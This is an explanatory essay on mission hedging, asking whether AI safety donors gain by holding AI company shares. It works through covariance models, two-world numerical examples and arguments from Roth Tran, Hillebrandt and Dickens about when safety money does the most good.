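# Are AI company shares a useful hedge for people who fund AI safety?

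## What it means to hedge with AI shares

AI safety is the research, policy and advocacy work that aims to keep powerful AI systems from causing disaster. Private donors fund a large part of it, and some of them invest their money now and plan to give it later. Many of these donors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but they disagree widely about when it will come. If it comes early, companies that build AI may become far more valuable. Safety work may also need money most then, because there would be less time to do it. A donor who owned shares in AI companies would then have more to give when safety work needed it most. This strategy is called mission hedging, an idea that the economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced for charitable endowments.

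A donor who has money today and will spend it on AI safety some years from now must choose where to keep it in the meantime. It can go into AI equity, meaning shares or other ownership stakes in companies whose profits depend on AI, or into a fund that owns a little of everything. How fast to give is a separate question. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that AI safety funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. At the time, they were spending at most 3%. At the 5% rate, more than half of the money would still be invested after ten years, so the choice of investment matters even to donors who accept that advice.

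### The financial terms

A share is part-ownership of a company. According to FINRA's *Stocks*, a guide from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, shareholders can make money from dividends, which are some of the company's profits paid out to them, or by selling their shares for more than they paid. The return is what an investor gets back relative to what they put in. It is easiest to write as a multiple, so a return of 1.5 turns $100 into $150. The expected return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by how likely each one is.

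Volatility is the size of the swings around that average. The usual measure is the standard deviation of yearly changes, which is roughly how far a typical year lands from the average year. AI shares are very volatile. Nvidia, which designs the chips that train most large AI models, lost 60% of its price in 2022 (Todd, 2024, *AI stocks could crash*). Chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026, according to *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026).

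Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from minus 1 to 1. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Asset Allocation, Diversification, and Rebalancing* (2009) gives the example of a street vendor who sells both umbrellas and sunglasses. Sales of the two are negatively correlated because rain helps one and hurts the other, so the vendor's revenue varies less than it would with either product alone. Diversification applies the same idea to investing, by spreading money over many assets that do not all fall together. For example, an index fund that tracks the whole stock market owns shares in thousands of companies.

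A hedge is a position that pays off when a particular risk the investor already faces goes badly. In *Hedging*, Heckinger and Ruffini (2015) give the example of a European company that expects $5 million from an American client. At an exchange rate of $1.2195 to the euro, the payment is worth €4,100,041. The company fears a stronger euro, so it buys currency futures, contracts that gain value if the euro rises. If the euro rises to $1.30, the payment loses €253,887 of its value and the futures gain €253,885. If the euro falls to $1.20, the payment gains about €66,600 and the futures lose about the same. The company has given up a possible gain for certainty, which is why Heckinger and Ruffini describe hedging as a way to limit losses rather than make money. They also warn that most hedges are imperfect. For example, a buyer of jet fuel may have to hedge with crude oil, and the two prices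 don't always move together.

The donor's hedge is like the jet-fuel hedge, but looser. No contract has a payout that rises and falls with the good that safety money can do, so the donor has to use AI shares as a substitute. The European company hedges to make its income steadier, while the donor wants to do the most expected good and will accept quite unsteady wealth to do it.

### Two worlds, worked through

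Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive either sooner than expected (the early-AI world) or later (the late-AI world). AI equity multiplies the donor's money by 2.4 in the early-AI world and 0.6 in the late-AI world. The fund multiplies it by 1.5 in both, so the two investments have the same expected return. A "unit of good" below is an arbitrary measure of what a dollar of safety spending achieves.

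| | Early-AI world | Late-AI world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar in AI equity becomes | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| One dollar in the fund becomes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Good per dollar, if money matters more early | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good per dollar, if money matters less early | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

If a dollar does twice as much good in the early world as in the late one, AI shares do a fifth more good on average than the fund, even though their average returns are the same. A dollar in AI shares grows to $2.40 in the early world and does 4.8 units of good there. In the late world it shrinks to 60 cents and does 0.6 units, for an average of 2.7. A dollar in the fund does 3 units of good in the early world and 1.5 in the late one, for an average of 2.25.

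If a dollar does only half a unit of good in the early world, perhaps because the important decisions come too fast for grants to affect them, the shares do 1.2 units of good there and 0.6 in the late world. That averages 0.9, against 1.125 for the fund, so the donor who bought AI equity now does a fifth less good, even though the shares pay the same as before. When the shares and the fund have equal expected returns, the shares do more good only if a dollar does more good in the early world than in the late one.

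The general rule behind this appears in *When to diversify?*, an essay on investing to give. Write M for the money the donor ends up with and V for the good that each dollar does. Then

expected good = (average M × average V) + covariance of M and V

Covariance is the volatility of M, times the volatility of V, times the correlation between them. The fund's covariance with V is zero because it pays the same in both worlds. The shares' covariance is 0.45 in the favourable case and minus 0.225 in the unfavourable one, and this accounts for the whole difference between the shares and the fund. Dividing the covariance by the average V gives an adjustment to the expected multiple. The donor can treat the shares as if their expected multiple were 1.8 instead of 1.5 in the favourable case, and 1.2 in the unfavourable case. Over ten years, the favourable adjustment adds about 1.8% a year to the financial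 return. The essay's term for this extra return is the mission-correlated return.

*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* attributes the gain from this kind of investing to correlation between returns and impact per dollar, rather than between returns and the state of the world. The danger of early AI is therefore not enough reason to want more money if it happens. The early-AI world could be the more dangerous one in both versions of the example, but the shares still harm the donor's plans in the second. When money does the most good in bad worlds, owning assets that pay off there narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes, which is hedging proper. Owning assets that pay off in worlds that are already going well widens the gap if money does the most good there, which the essay calls mission leveraging.

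Some donors may be in the unfavourable case. *Mission-correlated investing* gives the example of a patient philanthropy fund, which invests its money for a long time before giving it away and does the most good if AI comes late. Such a fund may want to hold fewer AI shares than an ordinary index fund does.

### Hedges, bets and pay packets

People who fund AI safety own AI shares for reasons that have little to do with hedging, such as the belief that the market underrates AI. Todd held about half of his stock market money in AI companies for that reason. In the same essay, he described mission hedging as a separate idea, in which donors lose money if AI shares crash, but probably at a time when transformative AI looks further off and the need is less urgent. Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, calls buying AI shares to beat the market "ordinary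 profit-seeking investing" rather than mission hedging, whatever cause the profits go to.

The two-world example shows the difference. Suppose the market price reflects even odds, but the donor thinks the early world has a 70% chance. By the donor's estimate, the shares now have an expected multiple of 1.86, against the fund's 1.5. That is a good reason to buy them, but it applies equally to someone saving for a house. The higher expected return can justify buying the shares even if they pay more in the world where a dollar does less good. If a dollar does only half a unit of good in the early world, then at the donor's odds the shares yield 1.02 expected units and the fund 0.975. A donor in that position should own AI shares for their expected return, but shouldn't call them a hedge.

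Other donors hold AI equity because their employer paid them in it. Lewars notes that many staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have most of their wealth in a single company's stock. Lock-ups and sale windows restrict when they can sell, but this explains only part of the concentration. When Anthropic staff could sell some shares in April 2026, buyers could not get as many as they wanted because staff preferred to keep them. Employees who keep shares they could sell have made an investment decision, but they may have done so as a bet, out of loyalty or through inertia.

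The hedging argument has to hold even for a donor with none of these motives, who starts with cash and thinks the market prices AI companies about right.

### The assumptions that decide the answer

Dickens's model depended on three unknowns: how the value of money changes with AI progress, how volatile that progress is, and how closely the best available investment follows it. Dickens fixed the other inputs or left them out, though some of them also matter a good deal. Whether AI shares are a useful hedge for a donor choosing today depends on six things.

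1. How the value of safety money changes with the arrival date. The sign of the answer depends on this. Dickens mostly assumed that a dollar does more good the faster AI advances, and admitted to having no strong justification for the formula. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes the opposite case for funders, chiefly because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. The same note has stakes in today's leading AI companies paying best if AI comes early. If both claims are right, the shares pay most in a world where extra money does less.

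2. How the shares pay in each world. The example has a correlation of exactly 1 between the shares and the value of money, which no real investment will match. A newcomer could overtake today's leading companies, or a share price could fall while the technology keeps improving; Todd thought that AI revenue merely failing to double in a year could set off a sell-off. *When to diversify?* uses a correlation of 0.3 for its AI donor. Put that into the favourable case, leaving the volatilities alone, and the shares' effective multiple drops from 1.8 to 1.59.

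3. What return the donor gives up. The example made expected returns equal, and they may not be. In the favourable case the shares could have an expected multiple as low as 1.25, against the fund's 1.5, before the donor would do better with the fund. Dickens sets a harder test by comparing the hedge with a diversified portfolio plus leverage, which means borrowing in order to invest more than one owns. If that portfolio earns five percentage points more than the hedge, then the hedge has to do five points better than its own average merely to catch up.

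4. Whether the donor can spend the gains in time. Profits that arrive with transformative AI, or after it, may come too late to make it safer. Suppose that in the early world the donor can find good uses for only $1.50 per dollar originally invested. In the favourable case the shares then average 1.8 units of good, while the fund still manages 2.25. A lock-up can have a similar effect, by leaving the owner rich on paper during the months that count.

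5. What other donors hold. The value of one donor's dollar depends on how much everyone else is giving. If most AI safety donors own AI equity, they will all be rich in the early world and will fund the best projects there without help; after a crash they will all be short of money together. Lewars expects a donated dollar to be worth most at exactly that moment. This could reverse the hedge for a newcomer even if it would have worked for a donor acting alone. In *When to diversify?*, where one risky company makes up 30% of the money that effective altruists plan to give, buying more of that company carries a negative mission-correlated return. Size matters as well. The example lets every dollar do as much good as the one before, which is a fair approximation for a small donor and a poor one for a foundation that pays for much of the field.

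6. What ownership itself does. Buying shares might help AI companies grow, which would be an odd thing for a safety donor to pay for. An estimate in *When to diversify?* puts the effect at about three cents of company size per dollar invested in an average listed American company, and less for the largest. Stakes in young private companies may matter more. Ownership could also sway the owner: one reader replied to Todd that donors with AI holdings would hesitate to support measures that hurt the companies. In the favourable case the shares' whole advantage is 0.45 units of good per dollar invested, so either effect would cancel it by doing that much damage.

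## When theory says a charity should own what it opposes

Mission hedging grew out of an argument about oil shares. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the Gates Foundation owned stock in companies such as Exxon and Shell, which harmed people the foundation was trying to help, and critics wanted it to sell. According to *Mission insurance* (2019), an article from the American Economic Association, the dispute gave Roth Tran the opposite idea, that some charities might do well to invest in the companies they are fighting.

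At the time, supporters of divestment wanted foundations to sell shares in companies they object to. Their opponents wanted a "firewall" between investing and giving, so that money managers could seek the best return for the risk regardless of what the companies do. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, pointed out that foundations following either policy overlook whether a company's shares pay off when the charity most needs money. She proved mathematically that charities meeting certain assumptions should use that connection, but the proof cannot establish that AI safety donors meet those assumptions.

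### A charity, a shock and a budget

Roth Tran's basic model has a single foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity, such as smoking. Events happen in a fixed order.

1. The foundation divides its endowment among different assets.
2. A shock changes both the amount of harmful activity and the returns on the assets. For example, a government weakens its tobacco advertising laws, so more people smoke and tobacco shares go up.
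3. The foundation sees what has happened and spends its whole endowment on reducing the activity.
4. Some harmful activity remains. The less there is, the higher the foundation's utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is by the foundation's own standards.

In the model, the foundation chooses its portfolio before it knows the shock and spends the money afterwards, so it always has time to respond. An AI safety donor might not have that time. The basic model also assumes that buying a company's shares does not increase the harm, but Roth Tran drops this assumption in an extended version.

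Now suppose the foundation moves one dollar from asset k to asset j. Write D for the return on j minus the return on k, so the move leaves the foundation D dollars richer, or poorer if D is negative. Write V for the marginal utility of money, which is the good that one more dollar does. In any particular outcome, the move is worth V times D. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

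change in expected utility = covariance of V and D + (average V × average D)

Roth Tran's central result is that a charity gains from moving money into an asset that outperforms the alternative in situations where a dollar does more good. The charity also gains from a higher expected return, and a low enough expected return can cancel the benefit of having more money when it does more good.

Her main example is a charity that fights lung cancer. Let j be a tobacco company and k an index fund. The tobacco shares beat the fund when smoking increases and the charity has more people to help, and do worse than the fund when smoking declines and the charity has less to do. In the extreme case, the company goes bankrupt and the charity loses its investment, but by then it has achieved its mission and doesn't need the money. Such a charity might therefore want to own more tobacco shares than an ordinary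 investor does.

### Which kind of risk is worth taking

Roth Tran then splits the result using the Capital Asset Pricing Model, a standard theory of how markets set expected returns. In this theory, a share's return has three parts: the risk-free rate, which an investor could earn on something like a short-term government bond; a part that moves with the whole stock market, in proportion to the share's beta; and a part specific to the company. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise or fall twice as much as the market. Investors earn a higher expected return for bearing market risk, but nothing extra for firm-specific risk, because they could get rid of it by diversifying.

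With this split, the change in expected utility is the sum of three effects:

- **Expected return:** average V × average D
- **Market risk:** (beta of j − beta of k) × covariance of V and the market's return above the risk-free rate
- **Firm-specific risk:** covariance of V and the difference between the firm-specific returns of j and k

A charity that trains unemployed people probably needs money most in a recession, when the market is down, so it might prefer shares with a low beta. A charity that protects open land might prefer a high beta if developers build faster when the market booms. Smoking rates can change without much effect on the wider economy, so the lung cancer charity's reason to own tobacco shares comes from firm-specific risk.

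Ordinary investors diversify to avoid firm-specific risk, which makes their wealth less steady without raising their expected return. The foundation in Roth Tran's model may want more of this risk. If two shares have the same beta, in theory they have the same expected return and differ only in their firm-specific risk. The foundation then does better with whichever share tends to pay more when a dollar does more good. Charities with a firewall between their investments and their grantmaking hold too few such shares because they ignore this benefit, and charities that divest hold even fewer.

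Unlike tobacco, transformative AI would change the whole economy, and might move the whole stock market with it. Some of the hedge would then come from market risk, which a donor could get from an index fund, using leverage if they wanted more. The case for holding AI companies' shares in particular depends on the part of their returns that market movements don't explain.

### When a dollar does more good

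The proof works only if V is higher when there is more of the harmful activity. Roth Tran gives two reasons this might be true.

A dollar can do more good when a problem is worse, for two reasons. First, damage can accelerate. A species may hardly suffer from losing the first part of its habitat, but losing the last part would wipe it out, so a dollar that saves an acre does more good when few acres are left. Second, some programmes work in proportion to the size of the problem. If an advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit, the same money helps 10,000 people in a country with a million smokers and 20,000 in a country with two million.

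The algebra behind this is short:

rise in V as initial harm grows = (curvature of utility × effect of money × effect of initial harm) + (slope of utility × change in money's effect as harm grows)

The "effects" are effects on the harm remaining at the end, so the effect of money is negative and the effect of more initial harm is positive. If damage accelerates as harm grows, the curvature of utility is negative, so the first bracket multiplies two negative numbers and a positive one and is positive. The slope of utility is also negative, because harm is bad. If a programme works in proportion to the problem, money removes more harm when there is more to remove, so the second bracket multiplies two negative numbers and is also positive.

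Two signs in Roth Tran's working paper don't match its wording. The paper describes accelerating damage, which requires utility to have negative curvature, but it prints the curvature as positive or zero. A positive curvature would make the first bracket count against hedging. The sign must be a slip, because the paper also assumes that utility falls faster and faster as initial harm grows, which is impossible without negative curvature. The text also describes diminishing returns, but the printed sign means that each extra dollar does more good than the one before. Both signs were already in the 2015 draft. The central equation holds whatever the signs are, because it uses only the definition of covariance. The case for owning the harmful company requires V to rise with the harm, and both of the reasons above imply that it does.

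The model does not show that this condition holds for AI safety, and the reasons that make it plausible for smoking may not apply. Suppose that the risk of an AI disaster is 10% in the late-AI world and 20% in the early-AI world, and that a research programme removes a twentieth of the risk. That is half a percentage point in the late world and a full point in the early one, so money does twice as much good in the early world. But safety research takes time, and there is less of it in the early world. If haste halves the programme's effectiveness, so that it removes only a fortieth of the risk, money does equal good in both worlds and there is nothing to hedge. If haste cuts its effectiveness to a quarter, money does half as much good in the early world as in the late one, despite the higher risk.

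The foundation in Roth Tran's model is the only one working on its problem, but a growing danger can lead new donors and governments to contribute. They might fund the best projects first, so an additional dollar would achieve less.

The link between profit and harm is also weaker for AI. A tobacco company generally makes more money when people smoke more, and smoking is the harm. An AI company could make a fortune from systems that turn out to be safe. AI safety donors also mostly want to make AI less dangerous rather than reduce the amount of it. The model can still apply if the "harmful activity" is the pace of AI progress and the harm that remains is the risk of disaster. But then the charity needs faster progress both to raise the price of AI shares and to make safety money more valuable.

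Roth Tran told the AEA, "This is a specific strategy for specific foundations." A university, for example, has little reason to hedge with oil shares because its broad mission doesn't depend much on climate change. A donor who will only ever fund AI safety has the narrow mission she had in mind, but someone who plans to give to whichever cause looks best at the time doesn't. *When to diversify?* makes the same point about donors in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of giving that do the most good.

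### Turning the covariance into a return

The Total Portfolio Project, a group that studies how altruists should invest, published *When to diversify?* in late 2022. The paper's rule is that expected good equals average money times average good per dollar, plus the covariance of the two. Roth Tran's equation reduces to this rule if each dollar does as much good as the one before, so that V depends on the state of the world but not on how much the donor gives.

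In the favourable version of the two-world example, the covariance accounted for 0.45 of the shares' 2.7 units of good. Roth Tran's equation gives the same figure by a different calculation. Moving a dollar from the fund to the shares gains 90 cents in the early world, where each dollar does 2 units of good, and loses 90 cents in the late world, where each dollar does 1. That is 1.8 units gained in the early world and 0.9 lost in the late one, for an average gain of 0.45.

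To compare this with a financial return, *When to diversify?* measures impact per dollar relative to its own average. Then

mission-correlated return = correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of relative impact per dollar

In the example, the correlation is 1 and the shares' multiple has a volatility of 0.9. Impact per dollar is either 2 or 1, a third above or below its average of 1.5, so its relative volatility is one third. Multiplying the correlation by the two volatilities gives 0.3, which is how much the hedge raised the shares' effective multiple, from 1.5 to 1.8.

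The same formula works with yearly figures. As an illustration, an AI fund might have a volatility of 40% a year, and the relative value of safety money a volatility of 20%. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the mission-correlated return is 2.4% a year. If the correlation is 0.1, the return is 0.8%. If the correlation is zero, the mission-correlated return is also zero, however volatile the fund is.

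The formula could mislead a donor who relies on it for AI shares. Because it leaves out diminishing returns, volatility counts as a benefit whenever the correlation is positive. A donor who took it literally would buy shares in the most volatile AI company available and borrow to buy more. The formula for yearly returns is also an approximation. According to the essay, it is a good default but is most likely to be reasonable over short periods and for less volatile investments, and AI shares held for ten years meet neither condition.

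An example with only two possible worlds can show how the hedge works, but it can't represent a hedge that works imperfectly. If two quantities both vary between two outcomes, their correlation can only be 1 or minus 1.

### Extending the idea to AI

*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extends Roth Tran's idea beyond foundations and applies it to AI, among other causes. Donors worried about AI could buy shares in technology companies that might speed up dangerous systems, then give the profits to organisations that guard against the danger.

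In Hillebrandt's climate change example, a foundation does more good on average by holding oil shares as a hedge, even though they earn less on average than a diversified fund. The foundation has $1 million to invest. The fund earns $50,000 whatever happens, while the oil shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. Hillebrandt assumes that the two cases are equally likely and that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. On average, the profits from the oil shares then buy 3,050 healthy years, compared with 2,750 for the fund.

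The covariance identity shows where the gain comes from. The oil shares earn $35,000 on average, and $1,000 buys 55 healthy years on average. Multiplying these averages gives 1,925 healthy years, and the covariance adds 1,125. So the foundation loses 825 healthy years by accepting a lower return but gains 1,125 by having more money when each dollar buys more healthy years.

This result depends heavily on assuming that a dollar does ten times as much good under severe warming. With these returns, the oil shares do better only if it does more than four times as much. The example also counts only the profits as money to spend. If the foundation spent the whole endowment, as in Roth Tran's model, the oil shares would still buy 300 more healthy years than the fund, but out of a total of about 58,000, a gain of about half a percent instead of 11%.

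Hillebrandt added several conditions, including that the market for the investment must be efficient, so that other investors would have supplied the money anyway. Buying shares in a large listed company mostly meets this condition, but giving seed money to a new tobacco company doesn't, because the company might not exist without it. Investing in a young AI company that depends on private investors could fail the condition for the same reason.

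Ideally, the investment should also cause the harm, not just rise and fall with it. Medical device makers often do well when people are ill, but they can also do well when people are healthy, so they would be an unreliable hedge for a health charity. Roth Tran's equation requires only the covariance, but causation gives a donor some reason to expect the covariance to last.

A company can weaken the hedge by investing in alternatives to its own product. Hillebrandt's example is PHW, a German poultry producer that invested in a lab-grown meat startup. An animal welfare donor who bought PHW shares would partly be investing in an alternative to farmed chicken. Similarly, a technology company that earns most of its profits from advertising or online shopping is a diluted hedge against AI.

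Hillebrandt thought the strategy might work for AI, especially in a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes transformative over years rather than days or months. A donor would then have time to sell shares and make grants. He also warned that the value of money might rise with the harm at first and then fall once it is too late to do much. His example was again climate change, but the warning seems at least as relevant to AI. Suppose slow, fast and very fast AI progress are equally likely. AI shares multiply the donor's money by 0.5 in the slow world, 1.5 in the fast one and 2.5 in the very fast one, while a dollar does 1, 2 and 0.5 units of good. The covariance between the shares' return and the good a dollar does is about minus 0.17, because the shares return the most in the very fast world, where a dollar does the least good. A donor who ignored that world would find a positive covariance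 and think the hedge excellent.

Kit Harris raised a more basic objection in the comments on Hillebrandt's post, which was that it is often unclear whether an asset will rise or fall when money becomes more effective. Donors should own more of the asset if they are confident it will rise and less if they are confident it will fall, but the strategy has little to offer if it could go either way. Harris thought most discussions assumed that the "evil" asset would rise, when finding an asset with a reliable covariance in either direction might be most of the challenge.

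AI company shares could fall just when donations to AI safety would do more good. For example, a serious accident could make governments far more willing to regulate AI, so that a dollar spent on policy work does much more good. The same accident could make AI shares crash, and a donor who had bought them as a hedge would then have less money to give to that work.

Harris preferred Hillebrandt's career suggestions, such as working inside a company that might do harm in order to influence it or report on it. These rely on an insider's power, so they don't need a share price to move in the right direction.

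### How far to go

Even if all the conditions hold, Roth Tran's equation describes only a small shift from one asset to another. It can show that a donor should own somewhat more AI equity than they otherwise would, but the right amount depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the donor gets richer.

Risk aversion measures how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as the donor's wealth grows. At a value of 0, every dollar does as much good as the last. At 1, an extra dollar does half as much good when the donor has twice as much money, and at 2 it does a quarter as much. The table shows how much of the donor's money should go into AI equity in the favourable two-world example, with the rest in the fund.

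| Risk aversion | Best share in AI equity | Money in the early world, per dollar invested | Money in the late world, per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, or more with leverage | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 56% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 19% | 1.67 | 1.33 |

In every row, the shares and the fund have the same expected return, and a dollar does twice as much good in the early world as in the late one if the donor is equally rich in both. The donor should always own some AI shares, but the best amount ranges from a fifth of the portfolio to all of it.

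With risk aversion of 1, the donor should keep buying AI equity until they have twice as much money in the early world as in the late one. At that point an extra dollar does the same amount of good in both worlds and the covariance has fallen to zero, so buying more shares would only add risk. If money did half as much good in the early world instead of twice as much, the same calculation would give minus 56%, so the donor should bet against AI shares.

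This calculation assumes there is only one donor. If AI safety donors with a risk aversion of 1 already held 60% of their combined money in AI equity, a new donor who bought more would reduce the expected good, even though every assumption about AI in the example favours the hedge.

Roth Tran's claims about real foundations became more cautious as the paper developed. Roth Tran (2015) wrote in a draft that charities fighting climate change, lung cancer or cruelty to animals "should skew investment" towards the companies responsible, unless expected returns were too low. Roth Tran (2019) wrote in the published abstract that foundations "may benefit" from doing so. In the working paper, she had reviewed the evidence, found little agreement about the size of the trade-offs, and recommended that each foundation judge its own case.

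## Whether safety money is worth more if AI arrives sooner

An AI safety donor who follows Roth Tran's advice must first compare the value of safety money if AI arrives early with its value if AI arrives late. We can't test this directly, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and the judgement of people who give money away. To isolate the effect of the arrival date, this section assumes that every other donor is equally rich in both cases.

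Dickens's 2022 essay contains four accounts of how the value of money might depend on AI progress. They disagree about the direction.

### Faster progress and fewer ideas

Dickens mostly used the simplest assumption, that the value of a dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. If AI has advanced 10% further than expected, a dollar does 10% more good. He first built the formula for targets like carbon dioxide emissions, where this assumption is easy to believe.

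Under this account, a small surprise in AI progress changes the value of money only slightly. Dickens compared the donor to a bakery with a 10% profit margin and no costs except wheat. If the price of wheat rises 5%, the bakery loses about half its profit, so it badly needs a hedge. If AI gets 5% further ahead, the donor's dollar does only 5% more good. His estimates of the volatility of AI progress ran from about 4% to 20% a year. Small surprises can still add up over time. At 15% a year for ten years, with each year's surprise independent of the last, a world one standard deviation faster than the middle ends up with about 2.6 times the AI progress of a world one standard deviation slower. The favourable two-world example, in which a dollar does twice as much good in the early world, is within that range.

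Dickens doubted that such a smooth formula suits AI, because transformative AI may simply go well or disastrously. But he came back to the formula by comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might be the one that makes AI safe. Researchers draw the most promising ideas first, so each draw is worth less than the one before. If AI arrives soon, they make few draws, and the last is still fairly good. Other people also have less time to find the idea that a donor's grant would have paid for.

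The urn analogy implies that safety money is worth more if AI arrives sooner, but how much more depends on the ideas in the urn. Say researchers manage 20 draws in the early world and 60 in the late one. If the tenth idea drawn is a tenth as likely as the first to be the crucial one, the twentieth a twentieth as likely, and so on, then an extra draw is worth about three times as much in the early world. This matches the proportional formula, since AI arrives three times as fast. If instead the urn holds 100 equally promising ideas, the chance that nobody else finds a given idea is 80% in the early world and 40% in the late one, so paying for it is worth twice as much in the early world. With 1,000 equally promising ideas, the chances are 98% and 94%, and the arrival date hardly matters. The analogy therefore supports the hedge strongly only if good ideas run out quickly.

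Dickens himself thought a more accurate urn model would weaken the case for hedging. He put a 75% probability on the proportional formula overstating that case.

### When safety has a pass mark

In another scenario in the essay, transformative AI goes well if researchers do enough safety work before it arrives, and badly if they do less. Nobody knows how much is enough. An extra unit of research then matters only if it raises the total from too little to enough.

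Suppose the amount needed follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 60 units and a standard deviation of 20. Researchers complete 20 units in the early world and 60 in the late one. The chance that one more unit is decisive is proportional to the height of the curve at the total already reached:

height at x, relative to the peak = e^(−(x − mean)² / (2 × standard deviation²))

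The late world, with 60 units of research, is at the peak of the curve, where the height is 1, while the early world, with 20 units, is two standard deviations below the mean, where the height is e⁻², or 0.135. So an extra unit of research is about a seventh as likely to be decisive in the early world as in the late one. Nearly all the probability lies on amounts of research that the early world won't reach even with the donor's money.

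If the mean is 20 instead, the early world is at the peak of the distribution, and the late world almost certainly has enough work already. An extra unit is then about seven times as likely to be decisive in the early world as in the late one.

| Average research needed | Chance of success, early world | Chance of success, late world | Gain from one more unit, early | Gain from one more unit, late |
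|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 2% | 50% | 0.27 points | 2.0 points |
| 40 units | 16% | 84% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 units | 50% | 98% | 2.0 points | 0.27 points |

These values can be applied to the two-world example, where AI shares multiply the donor's money by 2.4 or 0.6 and the fund multiplies it by 1.5. If a dollar buys the same amount of research in both worlds, the shares do about 46% less good than the fund when the mean is 60, and about 46% more when it is 20. The assumptions about AI companies are the same in both cases. A donor should want money in the late world if they think safety is so hard that an early arrival is nearly hopeless, and in the early world if they think the late world will probably manage anyway.

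Dickens noted that the account gives research a high value only if the total amount of research is likely to be close to the amount required, so any advice based on it depends on guesses about both when AI will arrive and how difficult it will be to make safe. He also noted that the account could favour owning assets that do well when AI progress is slow, and he set the account aside.

Greater uncertainty about the pass mark weakens the result. With a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 60, an extra unit in the early world is about 80% as likely to be decisive as one in the late world, rather than a seventh as likely. A donor who doesn't know the order of magnitude might think that each doubling of research is equally likely to reach the pass mark. An extra unit is then worth three times as much after 20 units as after 60, as in the favourable urn. So the strongest case against the hedge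 requires the donor to be fairly confident that the problem is hard, and about roughly how hard it is.

### Money that grows until AI arrives

In the last of Dickens's accounts, each dollar has some chance of solving the problem, the chance shrinks with every dollar spent, and the donor's wealth keeps compounding until transformative AI arrives. An early arrival cuts the growth short. In symbols, a donor who starts with W dollars and earns a return of r a year for T years has

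money at arrival = W × (1 + r)^T

At 5% a year, $1 million becomes $1.28 million if AI arrives after five years and $2.65 million if it arrives after twenty. An extra percentage point of annual return would raise the first sum by 5% and the second by 21%. With a risk aversion of 1, the extra point does four times as much good if AI arrives after twenty years as it does if AI arrives after five. With a risk aversion of 2, it does about 1.8 times as much, because the donor has less money if AI arrives early and each dollar therefore does more good. In both cases, a steady advantage in returns is worth more when AI is late, whereas a hedge needs to be worth more when AI is early.

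Dickens found no reasonable inputs under which this account favoured putting the next dollar into the hedge. The inputs that did favour it were absurd, such as a hedge asset with 300% annual volatility.

Dickens's result is weaker evidence about the value of money than it looks, because the hedge could lose just by earning less than the leveraged portfolio it was compared with. The timing of the gain also matters. Suppose AI shares gain their advantage in a single early jump, when investors realise that AI is close, and the donor then leaves the money to grow. With a risk aversion of 1, an extra dollar today does the same amount of good whether AI arrives early or late. With a risk aversion of 2, it does about twice as much good if AI arrives early. A donor who lets the money grow and faces sharply diminishing returns could therefore still have a reason to hedge against sudden news.

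### The time it takes to use money

These accounts mostly leave out the months or years between a grant and useful work. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a toy model but warns that more money cannot instantly produce more research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same concern about evaluation standards, monitoring and other preparations. Some leaders of frontier labs forecast human-level AI by 2029, and if they are right, many of those preparations may not be ready in time.

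The time a new team needs to get started could remove most of the advantage of funding safety research in the early world. Suppose the early world leaves three years for research and the late world nine, and the field works at a steady pace, completing 20 units in the early world and 60 in the late one. With the favourable urn, an extra unit is worth three times as much in the early world. If the donor pays for a new team that spends its first two years hiring and learning the subject, one of its three paid years is productive in the early world, compared with seven of nine in the late world. A dollar therefore buys only 43% as much research in the early world, so it does 1.3 times as much good there instead of three times.

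If the team needs two and a half years to get going, a dollar does only 0.7 times as much good when AI arrives early as when it arrives late, and the case for the hedge reverses. A dollar does equal good in both cases if the team needs two years and three months. If the money goes to an existing group that needs only six months to expand, a dollar does about 2.6 times as much good when AI arrives early.

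The calculation favours the hedge because it assumes the donor can give at the start. Someone relying on AI shares has the extra money only after the shares rise. If that takes a year, the early world has two years left, and a team that needs two years to start up produces nothing in that time.

Whether safety money is worth more or less if AI arrives sooner can therefore depend on what the donor plans to fund. According to Forethought's research note, outreach to students is likely to be worth much less if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 than if that takes until 2035 or 2045. The same is true of supporting candidates for junior political office, because they need years to reach a more influential one. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth most if time is short. Before the shares rise, a donor who wants the hedge to work would need to list projects that can use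 money quickly.

Some donors have responded to the same worry by giving sooner. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman reports that he and his wife had given half their income since 2014 but drew on savings to give 81% in 2025. One of his reasons is that money spent now can help set up organisations that will spend later money better. His decision shows how one family weighs time against money, but it is weaker evidence about the hedge, since organisations founded today could be useful whether AI arrives sooner or later.

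### How much the future is worth

The accounts above count a reduction in risk as equally good whenever it happens. Forethought's note adds a factor for what humanity gains by avoiding disaster. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and separates the two parts of the value of preventing AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from people:

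value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

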